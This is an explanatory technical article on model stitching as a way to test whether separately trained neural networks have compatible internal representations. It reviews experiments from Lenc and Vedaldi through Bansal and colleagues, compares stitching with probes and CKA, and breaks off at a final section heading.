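# Model stitching as a test of whether neural networks have compatible representations

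## How two networks are stitched together

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small connecting map. Researchers train only this map, then measure how well the combined network performs. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for networks that recognise images, and researchers have since applied it to language models. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data end up with different weights but often nearly the same accuracy. Stitching offers evidence about whether they work the same way inside, which accuracy alone does not reveal.

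### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the new list on. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and each place in the list is a unit. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per class. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers.

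After training, a given input always produces the same activations at a given layer. The layer therefore defines a function from inputs to lists of numbers, and this function is the network's representation at that layer. A network $f$ with $m$ layers is a chain of functions, $f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, applied from right to left. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, write $f_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ layers and $f_{>i}$ for the rest, so the representation of an input $x$ at layer $i$ is the vector $f_{\le i}(x)$.

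### Building the stitched network

Take two trained networks, $f$ and $g$. Cut $f$ after layer $i$ and keep the first part; $f$ is the sender. Cut $g$ after layer $j$ and keep the last part; $g$ is the receiver. Freeze both parts, so that no weight in either can change. Between them insert a stitching layer $T$, which turns a vector of the sender's activations into a vector of the size that the receiver's later layers take in. The stitched network is

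$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}.$$

An image passes through the sender's early layers, then $T$, then the receiver's later layers, which output class scores. Training adjusts only $T$. The experimenter then measures performance on held-out data, meaning inputs not used in training. This method has barely changed over the years. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to large pretrained vision models with every original weight frozen, and counts two models as stitchable if the stitched network's accuracy is at most negligibly below the receiver's.

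It may seem purer to leave $T$ out and plug the sender straight into the receiver. A toy case with two units shows why that fails. Suppose that on some image the sender's activations are $(3, 1)$. The receiver computes the same two features, but its units stand in the opposite order and one of them runs at double scale, so its own activations on that image are $(1, 6)$. Its remaining layers output the second number minus the first, which is 5. Feed them the sender's vector directly and they output $1 - 3 = -2$. Nothing is missing from the sender's vector; the numbers merely sit in the wrong places at the wrong scale. A matrix repairs this:

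$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the output is 5 again. The order of units in a layer is an accident of the random start, so direct plugging-in would fail even for two networks that were identical except for a reshuffling of their units, as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out.

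Most experimenters let $T$ be an affine map, $T(a) = Ma + b$, which multiplies by a matrix $M$ and then adds a fixed vector $b$, called the bias. The bias handles constant offsets. If the receiver's first unit were also 4 higher on every input, a matrix alone could not in general reproduce the shift, but adding $(4, 0)$ would. The matrix need not be square, so the two layers can differ in width. The map has to stay simple because a powerful enough $T$ could learn to turn any representation into any other, and the result would then reflect the power of $T$ rather than the compatibility of the two networks.

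### Images and tokens

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, arrange their activations on a grid rather than in a single list. Each of the $h \times w$ positions in the image has a vector of $c$ numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to one kind of visual pattern. The usual stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map from the sender's channels to the receiver's channels at every position. This mixes the channels at each position without moving information between positions.

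Using a 1×1 convolution keeps $T$ small. If both networks have 64 channels at the chosen layer, the convolution has 64 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 4,160 parameters in total. An unrestricted matrix between the same two layers would need about 4.3 billion on a 32 × 32 grid. If the two grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity first resize the sender's grid by interpolation. Bansal and colleagues also normalise before and after the convolution, which makes training easier without widening the range of maps that $T$ can express.

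Many of the image experiments use residual networks, or ResNets, which are made of blocks. Each block adds its result to its own input, which reaches the addition through a shortcut around the block. The natural place to cut is between blocks, after the addition, because the activations inside a block are only part of what the later layers receive, and the shortcut carries the rest. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that cuts inside a block gave very similar results but were harder to interpret.

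A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (short pieces of text or patches of an image) and keeps one vector per token. The stitching layer applies the same affine map to every token's vector. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) applies this map to the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

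### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

Csiszárik and colleagues gave the two standard methods their names. Task loss matching trains $T$ to make the whole stitched network do well on a task. Writing $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers in $T$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}\big((g_{>j} \circ T_\theta \circ f_{\le i})(x),\, y\big)\big],$$

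where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. The error signal travels back from the output through the receiver's frozen layers to $T$, and only $T$ changes. As the correct answer $y$ one can use the true label or the intact receiver's own output. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both, found that the results tracked each other closely, and settled on the second.

Direct matching ignores the task. It fits $T$ so that its output lies as close as possible to the activations that the receiver's own early layers produce on the same inputs. Run $n$ inputs through both networks and stack the activation vectors as the rows of two matrices, $A$ for the sender and $B$ for the receiver. The best linear map is the solution of a least-squares problem,

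$$\min_M \|AM - B\|_F, \qquad M = A^{\dagger}B,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, an extension of the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. A column of ones at the end of $A$ supplies the bias and makes the map affine. For grids and token sequences, each position or token contributes its own row, so a few images go a long way: Balogh and Jelasity use 100. No labels enter the calculation, and the receiver's later layers run only afterwards, when the experimenter tests the result.

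In the two-unit example, suppose a second image gives $(0, 2)$ in the sender and $(2, 0)$ in the receiver. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 6 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^{\dagger}B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the matrix found above, transposed because the activations now stand in rows. Direct matching has this one solution. Task loss matching has many, because only the difference between the receiver's two units affects the output. A map that sends $(a, b)$ to $(0, 2a - b)$ turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 5)$. That is not the vector $(1, 6)$ that the receiver's own layers produce, yet the output is still 5, and it is right for every other input too.

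Researchers often combine the two methods. Csiszárik and colleagues start task loss matching from the least-squares solution, because training from a random start sometimes got stuck at a poor result. They fitted roughly 20,000 stitching layers, most in under 15 minutes each. Backpropagating through half a language model can take substantial compute, so Chen and colleagues use a form of direct matching. Mai and colleagues add another objective, which compares the stitched network's final features with the receiver's instead of comparing features at the cut.

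### The stitching penalty

How good is good enough? The natural yardstick is the intact receiver, whose later layers the stitched network borrows. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the lowest loss that any permitted stitching layer can reach, minus the loss of the receiver on its own:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}) - \mathcal{L}(g).$$

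$\mathcal{T}$ is the family of maps the experimenter allows, such as all 1×1 convolutions, and $\mathcal{L}$ now stands for the loss or error rate over the whole data distribution. A penalty of zero means that the receiver performs as well with the sender's early layers as with its own, and a negative penalty means that it performs better. The paper mistakenly says that the sender's representation is at least as good when the penalty is "non-negative", but the formula requires zero or less. The appendix has the correct sign and reports a negative penalty for layers trained on more data than the receiver's.

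Chen and colleagues connected the early layers of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to the later layers of the larger GPT-2 medium. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. GPT-2 medium alone had a loss of 2.77 and the stitched model 3.08, a penalty of 0.31. When they connected the early layers of GPT-2 medium to the later layers of GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.35, against 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone, a penalty of 0.28. Each direction is a separate test with its own stitching layer, and a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

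No one can search all of $\mathcal{T}$, so in practice the experimenter fits $T$ on training data and estimates the penalty on test data. A low measured penalty shows directly that a workable map exists, but a high one may reflect poor training of $T$, which makes the penalty look larger than it is.

Other papers express this comparison differently. Csiszárik and colleagues, like Balogh and Jelasity, use relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. In the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) subtract the original network's quality from the stitched network's, so a negative number means the stitched network performs worse. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measure the penalty in cross-entropy and set negative values to zero.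 They prove that the result equals how much more usable information about the correct answer the receiver's own activations contain than the sender's. Information counts as usable only if the receiver's later layers can use it with the help of a permitted stitching layer.

### Probes, fine-tuning and CKA

A linear probe is an older test that takes less compute. It discards everything after the cut and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations. Bansal and colleagues object that this underrates early layers, whose information is seldom in a form that a linear classifier can separate, even when later layers can use it. A stitched network keeps the later layers, which act as a nonlinear decoder. A probe also involves only one network, so it cannot show whether two are compatible.

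Full fine-tuning, by contrast, is too flexible. It keeps the sender's early layers and trains all the later ones, which can then make up for almost any flaw in the early layers. When Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of a randomly initialised ResNet and trained the rest, the results did not always distinguish those random layers from trained ones. Stitching random layers into a trained receiver did give a high penalty, at least at later cuts. At the earliest layers the penalty stayed low even for the random network, so a low penalty there is only weak evidence of compatibility.

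Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, involves no training at all. For each network one records how similar every pair of inputs is, judged by their activations, and CKA measures how well the two sets of pairwise similarities agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its common linear form, with the mean of each column of $A$ and $B$ subtracted beforehand,

$$\text{CKA}(A, B) = \frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F}.$$

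Rotating a representation, reordering its units or rescaling all of them together leaves its CKA score unchanged, but stretching one unit alone can change it. If the two units of the toy sender have equal variance and are uncorrelated, its CKA with the toy receiver is $5/\sqrt{34}$, about 0.86, although a stitching layer joins the two with no penalty. CKA can also stay high when the stitching penalty is large. Shuffling the positions of an image grid in the same way for every input does not affect CKA, but it destroys the spatial layout that later convolutional layers depend on, and a 1×1 convolution cannot restore it. CKA gives a pair of networks the same score whichever comes first, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 has no obvious practical meaning. The stitching penalty is measured in units of the task, so a penalty of three percentage points of error means that the swap lowers accuracy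 by at most that much.

### Functional and representational similarity

These contrasts reflect two ideas of what it means for networks to be alike. Representational similarity, which CKA measures, concerns their activations, while functional similarity concerns the outputs they produce from those activations. Klabunde and colleagues class stitching as a functional measure because, although it uses intermediate layers of both networks, its result is based on task performance.

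Almudévar and Ortega define the distinction exactly. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if, once either one is known, the other adds no information about the correct answer. They are representationally similar if, once either one is known, the other adds no information about the input itself. For example, two classifiers might both encode that a photograph shows a dog, while only one encodes the colour of the grass. Their representations are functionally similar for the task of naming the animal, but they are not representationally similar. Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input, but the reverse is not true. This is one reason to doubt whether a successful stitch shows that two representations are alike.

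Csiszárik and colleagues cut a trained ResNet and rejoined the two parts with a linear stitching layer that initially left the activations unchanged. They then trained that layer to maintain task performance while lowering the centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity, between its output and the original activations. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of about 0.92 for their ordinary stitches between separately trained ResNets, but accuracy barely changed.

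## Equivalence and coverage in the first stitching experiments

Two convolutional networks with different weights might detect the same visual patterns but keep them in different channels, or they might rely on different patterns. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) asked whether such differences are "genuine or just apparent" and used the first stitching layer to test this. They presented their paper, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, at a conference in 2015.

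### From equivariance to stitching

The test grew out of another problem. Suppose someone turns an image upside down. The activations inside a network change, and Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to know whether they change in a simple, predictable way. Write $\phi(x)$ for the representation of an image $x$, and $tx$ for the image after a transformation $t$ such as a flip or a rotation. The representation is equivariant to $t$ if a single simple map $M_t$ predicts the new activations from the old ones:

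$$\phi(tx) \approx M_t\,\phi(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

They looked for affine maps of this kind in AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. AlexNet sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its top-1 error, the share of test images for which its highest-scoring class is wrong, is 43%. The error rose to 75% on upside-down images. A trained map inserted after the first convolutional layer brought it back to 43%, and one inserted after the fifth reduced it to 51%.

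Lenc and Vedaldi trained such maps both by direct matching, with $\phi(tx)$ as the target, and by task loss matching. From the third convolutional layer onwards, task loss matching gave a much lower classification error, even though direct matching reproduced the activations more closely.

Stitching changes the network that supplies the early layers and leaves the image alone. The target $\phi(tx)$ becomes $\phi'(x)$, the receiver's own representation of the same image, and the map becomes a stitching layer $T$ with $\phi'(x) \approx T\phi(x)$. Lenc and Vedaldi still used task loss matching and called the resulting hybrids "Franken-CNNs".

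### Three senders for AlexNet

AlexNet was the receiver in the 2015 experiment. The three senders had nearly the same architecture and differed in their training data: ImageNet, the Places collection of scene photographs, or a mixture of both. Lenc and Vedaldi always trained the stitching layer on ImageNet images. The top-1 errors of the stitched networks were as follows.

| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
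|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

When they passed the sender's activations on unchanged, the error exceeded 99%, about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Even the worst stitch in the table did far better than that. An affine map could therefore remove much of the difference between separately trained networks.

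Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that Conv1 and Conv2 are generic image codes and that Conv5 is more specific to the task. The conclusion about Conv5 is well supported. The architecture and cut are the same across each row, so the training data are the obvious explanation for the widening gap, and adding ImageNet pictures to the Places data closes most of it. Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) repeated the experiment in a longer journal version with the same title (printed in 2019) and extended it to the fully connected layers. At the last hidden layer, the error was 47.3% with an ImageNet sender, 56.2% with the mixed one and 75.4% with the Places one, compared with 42.5% for AlexNet alone.

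The Conv1 row is weak evidence that early layers are generic, because Bansal and colleagues later found that even an untrained sender stitches well at the earliest cuts, and Lenc and Vedaldi report no such comparison. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues provide better evidence in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split ImageNet's classes at random into two sets of 500 and trained a network on each. They then froze the first layers of one network and trained new upper layers on top of them for the other set of classes. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third slightly less well, and layers four to seven clearly worse. Since the upper layers were new, this shows that early features are useful for other classes, which is a weaker property than fitting into an existing receiver.

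### Why coverage runs one way

The 2015 paper called two representations equivalent if some map leads from one to the other. But a map in one direction does not guarantee a map back, and the journal version separates the two ideas. A representation $\phi$ covers $\phi'$ if there is a map $T$ such that

$$\phi'(x) \approx T\phi(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

Two representations are equivalent only if each covers the other. Suppose $\phi$ records an object's shape and colour, and $\phi'$ records only its shape. A stitching layer can drop the colour, so $\phi$ covers $\phi'$. Unless shape determines colour, no stitching layer can recover the colour from $\phi'$, so $\phi'$ does not cover $\phi$.

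Even if $\phi$ contains all the information needed to compute $\phi'$, that information may be in a form that an affine map can't use. For example, a unit with value $a$ determines $a^2$, but no affine map computes $a^2$ from $a$ over a range of values. If $\phi$ were invertible, some map to $\phi'$ would always exist, however complicated, because one could reconstruct the image from $\phi$ and run the other network on it. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore care about the structure of the map as well as its existence.

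By these definitions, the AlexNet experiment showed at most coverage, not equivalence. All the senders fed into AlexNet, and neither version of the paper reports feeding AlexNet's early layers into the other three networks, although the journal version still uses the phrase "a strong level of equivalence". The experiment also did not fully meet the definition of coverage, which requires $T$ to reproduce the receiver's activations, because it checked only whether the stitched network classified images correctly.

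### Stitching a network to itself

The journal version adds a study of different layers within one network, CNET, a close variant of AlexNet with an error of 42.5%. Lenc and Vedaldi cut CNET at eight places, stitched every cut to every other, and fitted each stitching layer three times from different random starts. Lenc's doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Representation of spatial transformations in deep neural networks* (2018), gives the full matrix. The table below shows the mean errors for the five convolutional layers, C1 to C5. Each row is the layer where the sender stops, and each column is the layer whose output the stitching layer must replace.

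| Sender stops at | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 43.0% | 83.1% | 94.7% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| C2 | 54.0% | 45.9% | 70.5% | 80.7% | 79.2% |
| C3 | 51.6% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| C4 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 44.3% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| C5 | 58.2% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 53.9% | 45.4% |

The stitched network skips layers above the diagonal, and its error is often very large. Below the diagonal, it runs some layers twice, and its error usually stays within a few points of the original network's, except when the target is C1. Lenc and Vedaldi summarise this by saying that later layers cover earlier ones but not the reverse. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports the same pattern in residual networks.

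C1 fails to cover C5 because the stitch is restricted to affine maps, and a single affine map would have to reproduce the nonlinear computation of four convolutional layers. If only information mattered, C1 should cover C5, since CNET computes C5 from C1 and C5 therefore cannot contain anything about the image that C1 lacks.

The success in the other direction is harder to interpret. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that the stitching layer learns to "undo" several layers, rebuilding an equivalent of the earlier activations from the later ones. But the classification test only requires the stitching layer to pass on the object's identity in a form that survives being processed by the middle layers again. Reconstruction certainly has limits, because when they tried to map activations back to the input pixels, the error stayed above 94%.

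### Senders with a different architecture

In their third study, Lenc and Vedaldi used two stronger networks, VGG16 (28.5% error) and ResNet-50 (24.6% error). Because the architectures differ, no cut in one obviously corresponds to a cut in the other, so they tried many pairs of cuts.

Stitching in VGG16's last pooling layer, which condenses the output of all its convolutional layers, at AlexNet's own last pooling layer lowered AlexNet's error from 42.5% to 34.9%, a stitching penalty of −7.6 points. AlexNet's three fully connected layers can evidently use better features than the ones they trained with. Stitching in the same VGG16 layer as early as C2 also lowered the error, to 39.9%. Because this layer can replace any AlexNet layer from C2 onwards, it is difficult to say which one it resembles.

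In the opposite direction, AlexNet only partly covered VGG16. The best stitch, between the earliest cuts, had an error of 41.7%, well above VGG16's own 28.5%. ResNet-50 did better as a sender to VGG16, reaching 31.4% when its final block replaced VGG16's last convolutional layer. Most stitches between earlier layers of those two networks did much worse. With VGG16 as the sender and ResNet-50 as the receiver, every stitch had an error above 90%.

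Lenc and Vedaldi concluded from these results that deeper and larger representations tend to cover shallower and smaller ones, but that the converse does not hold. VGG16, for example, failed to cover ResNet-50. They also concluded that networks trained for the same task tend to learn approximately equivalent representations. Bansal and colleagues later extended this claim to networks trained in very different ways.

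### Does spatial resolution predict compatibility?

The journal version also claims that a layer's spatial resolution, meaning the size of its grid of positions, is a better guide to compatibility than its depth. The thesis names spatial resolution as the main factor, ahead of architecture and target task.

Resolution matters within CNET. C1 has a grid of 55 × 55 positions, C2 one of 27 × 27, and C3 to C5 all have 13 × 13. As the table shows, skipping a layer raises the error less within that last group than when moving into it from a larger grid. Part of the increase comes from the stitching layer itself, as Lenc and Vedaldi acknowledge. It shrinks a grid by nearest-neighbour sampling, which keeps roughly one position in four when each side halves. But the change of resolution doesn't fully determine the error, which ranges from 53.7% to 96.7% among CNET stitches that shrink the grid by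 the same factor of about 2.1. Depth also makes a difference when the resolution is constant. Replacing C5 with C4 gives an error of 48.3%, while replacing it with the pooling layer just before C3 gives 60.8%.

The claim looks even weaker across architectures. In the thesis's results with VGG16 as the sender, a VGG16 layer with the closest grid size gave the lowest error at only one of the eight AlexNet cuts, the last pooling layer. At most of the others, VGG16's final pooling layer gave the lowest error despite having a coarser grid. The stitch between ResNet-50's first layer and VGG16's second block had an error of 99.7%, even though both have grids of 112 × 112.

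Lenc and Vedaldi base their argument partly on ResNet-50's final layers, which they judge to be more like VGG16's last convolutional layers than its fully connected ones. But they report no stitches into VGG16's fully connected layers for comparison. The thesis's stronger version also conflicts with the Places experiment, where resolution and architecture were practically constant and a change in training data alone raised the error at the last hidden layer from 47.3% to 75.4%. A fairer reading is that a mismatch in resolution can spoil a stitch, though matching resolution is not enough to make one succeed. The grid shrinks with depth in all these networks, so the experiments were poorly suited to separating the effects of resolution and depth.

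### What a failed stitch can mean

The diagonal of the CNET matrix, where the stitching layer joins a layer to itself, is a useful check on the method. A perfect solution exists there, which is to pass every activation on unchanged. Lenc and Vedaldi started the stitching layer from random values, and training never quite found that solution. The error was between 0.5 and 3.4 points above the original at every cut. Since there is only one representation, this gap measures how far training fell short rather than any difference between representations.

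They attribute the loss to what Yosinski and colleagues call fragile co-adaptation. Yosinski's group froze a network's lower layers, replaced its upper layers with random ones and retrained those on the same classes. Accuracy recovered fully when they froze one or two layers, but not when they froze three to six, and it was lowest at four and five. They attributed this to neighbouring layers adjusting to each other during joint training in ways that the upper layers cannot relearn alone. The parallel with self-stitching is loose, because both halves of a self-stitch keep their trained weights and only the trivial map between them has to be learned.

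In the journal version, stitching CNET's early layers into AlexNet raised the error by 1.0 to 5.0 points, depending on where the networks were joined. The loss from stitching CNET to itself, whatever its cause, accounts for at least half of that rise at every convolutional layer. The two networks may therefore be more compatible than the raw errors suggest.

Large failures are ambiguous too. The sender may lack information that the receiver needs, it may hold that information in a form that an affine map cannot convert, or training may have failed to find a good map that exists. The first explanation is impossible for one stitch in the CNET matrix, from C1 to the pooling layer that follows it. Between these layers, CNET applies only fixed, untrained operations, such as setting negative values to zero and keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood, so C1 completely determines the pooled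 activations. The stitch still had an error of 93.8%, which is worse than the 83.1% for the stitch from C1 to C2, even though that stitch skips more of the network.

Another entry suggests that training affected the results. The stitch from C5 to C4 had a mean error of 53.9% with a standard deviation of 14.3 points over its three random starts, so the same pair of layers could look fairly compatible or quite incompatible depending on the start. Lenc and Vedaldi observe that results are generally stable for compatible representations and unstable for others. Even so, when a single run does poorly, another might have done better.

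The same uncertainty applies to VGG16 and ResNet-50. Lenc and Vedaldi suspect that VGG16's features do not suit ResNet-50 because VGG16 lacks a residual network's shortcuts. Missing information about the objects is an unlikely cause, at least for VGG16's last layers, since AlexNet's final layers reached an error of 34.9% with features from those layers. The cause could still be the form of the features or the fitting of the map. All the stitching layers had the same training schedule, seven epochs at a constant learning rate. In the thesis, Lenc calls the reason for the incompatibility "still an open question".

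## Stitching connectivity and the claim that successful networks learn alike

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that networks trained for the same task learn approximately equivalent representations. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested a broader version of that claim on networks that differed in random initialization, training objective, labels or amount of training data.

They describe two deliberately extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces different internal representations, and no network's layers can be used in another. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. The name comes from Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

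If the Anna Karenina picture is right, the early layers of any successful network should fit into any other with little loss. Bansal and colleagues call this prediction "all roads lead to Rome". Their further prediction, "more is better", is that a network with more data, more width or longer training should have a better version of the same representation, so its early layers should improve a weaker receiver. The Rome slogan now also refers to a wider theory that brains and artificial networks all converge on one representational structure. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that such systems share some representations but argues that systematic differences between them contradict the strong form of the theory.

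### Stitching connectivity and mode connectivity

Take two trained networks $f$ and $g$ with the same architecture of $m$ layers. For each $i$ from 0 to $m$, replace the first $i$ layers of $g$ with those of $f$ and fit the best permitted stitching layer:

$$S_i = g_{>i} \circ T_i \circ f_{\le i}, \qquad T_i = \arg\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(g_{>i} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}).$$

The sequence starts with $S_0 = g$ and ends with $S_m = f$, and the networks in between are hybrids with a growing share of $f$. The two networks are stitching-connected if every $S_i$ has a test loss comparable to that of $g$. The definition sets no threshold for "comparable". It also describes stitching the networks "to each other", but the sequence uses only $f$ as the sender, so the other direction needs its own sequence.

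Bansal and colleagues conjecture that two networks with the same architecture will be stitching-connected if they are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with independent random seeds and independent samples from the same data distribution, provided the architecture and distribution are "natural". SGD is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. The conjecture would be a substantive fact about SGD, because a large network has exponentially many weight settings that fit the training data, even without counting reorderings of units, and those settings could in principle classify images in very different ways.

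The name echoes mode connectivity, an earlier finding about the same kind of networks. Researchers had shown that a path through the space of weights often joins two trained networks, with low loss all the way along it. The path is usually curved. In the special case of linear mode connectivity, it is a straight line: if $\theta_f$ and $\theta_g$ are the two lists of weights, then

$$\mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\,\theta_f + \alpha\,\theta_g\big)$$

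stays nearly constant as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Straight paths appear when the two networks share their random start and the first part of their training.

A path of this kind changes all the weights at once, and the networks along it have no obvious interpretation. The stitching sequence has only as many steps as there are layers, and every layer of a hybrid except the stitching layer comes unchanged from $f$ or $g$. Stitching can also join networks trained on different tasks. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the property of weight paths closest to stitching connectivity, in which the features at every layer are linearly connected as well as the weights.

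Mode connectivity is a poor guide to whether networks behave alike. A 2022 study by Yunis and colleagues, which forms a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), found a high-dimensional region of low loss between the endpoints of several training runs. The endpoints were all accurate, but only a small number of correct predictions were common to all of them. The absence of a straight low-loss path between networks may be more informative. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites evidence that it indicates that the networks rely on different attributes of the input, and adds that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision.

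### Different seeds, objectives and labels

Bansal and colleagues began with pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and six architectures: ResNet-18, versions of it with half and double the width, the deeper ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which they trained on five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The stitching penalty was at most about 3 percentage points of error across the cuts. Networks trained on disjoint sets of images gave similar results. In the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues independently found that separately trained networks stitch with little loss.

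A three-point penalty is not trivial, since a ResNet-18 typically misclassifies only about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. Some of the penalty may come from imperfect fitting, as it did when Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network to itself.

In a harder test, Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks trained by different methods. Self-supervised methods learn from images without labels, for instance by training a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one photograph. The team took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with three such methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. Each had a linear classifier on top, so labels had influenced only the last layer. The receiver was a ResNet-50 trained end to end on ImageNet labels. The penalty was at most about 5 points. With SimCLR and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the stitch worked in both directions and the penalty was at most 3 points,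 in the same range as for two supervised networks with different seeds.

They then degraded the labels. One sender learned only to tell animals from objects, and three others trained with random labels on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The receiver was an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The first half of each sender's layers worked as well in the receiver as the receiver's own, except in the sender whose labels were all random. Later layers did worse. So "all roads lead to Rome" applies only to the early layers when the labels differ, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that training details can affect the later representations.

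### Better senders for weaker receivers

To test "more is better", Bansal and colleagues trained a receiver on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and stitched in senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. The layers trained on 25,000 images lowered the receiver's error. This was not guaranteed. A network trained on little data might have learned to detect sky or horizontal lines, while one trained on more data learned to detect eyes and furry ears. The weaker receiver would then have been unable to use the better features.

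The number of training images made little difference at the first few layers but a large difference in the middle. Bansal and colleagues inferred that some layers need less data than others. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images, froze roughly half its layers (those at the beginning and end), and trained the rest on the full dataset. Its accuracy came within 2 or 3 points of that of a network trained entirely on the full dataset.

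The same pattern held for training time and width. Layers from epoch 160 of a training run improved the same network at epoch 80, so the later representations were still compatible with the earlier network. Layers from wider networks improved narrower ones, but not the reverse. These experiments support the Anna Karenina picture better than a low penalty alone does, because a network that improves with stitched-in layers must be able to use what is better about them.

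### From low penalties to similar internals

We can infer from these results that the networks have similar representations only if the stitching layer is too weak to learn the task by itself, the penalty is low at every layer, and the penalty would be high if the representations differed.

To check that the stitching layer was weak, Bansal and colleagues used the untrained random network described earlier as the sender. The high penalty at the later cuts shows that the stitching layer cannot make good features out of bad ones. With two trained networks, enlarging the layer's convolutions from the usual 1×1 to as much as 9×9 barely changed the error.

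The paper's supplement interprets the random network's low penalty at the earliest cuts as evidence that trained early layers behave much like random ones, and notes that CKA supports the same conclusion. The low penalty could also be explained more simply, because a random first layer loses little information about the image. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, each first-layer filter typically covers a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, so it has 27 weights. The layer's 64 random filters almost certainly span the whole 27-dimensional space, so a 1×1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of them, could rebuild any trained filter if the nonlinearity after the filters didn't prevent an exact reconstruction.

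Even so, the test can detect some differences at the early cuts, since the network trained on random labels failed to match the standard one somewhere in the first half. The control's result may also depend on the set-up. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports low functional similarity for a random sender at every layer. When a trained sender was stitched into a random receiver instead, functional similarity rose with the depth of the cut, presumably because fewer random layers remained to degrade the sender's features. So at a late cut, the sender alone can account for much of a stitch's success.

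The remaining premise, that different internals would produce a high penalty, has the least support. Bansal and colleagues assert it when they explain why stitching connectivity is not trivial, but their negative control doesn't test it, because the random network they use can't solve the task. To support the premise, they would need to show that a sender that solves the task well in a different way fails to stitch. However, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that networks relying on different input patterns can be stitched together.

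Theory also gives no general reason to expect successful networks to learn the same representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied deep linear networks, which can be analysed exactly because they have no nonlinear steps. They found that robustness to noise in the weights constrained these networks to task-specific representations, but the level of generalisation error did not. If ordinary networks do converge, the explanation is probably an extra pressure of this kind, or the bias of SGD that Bansal and colleagues propose, rather than accuracy itself.

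### The case against CKA

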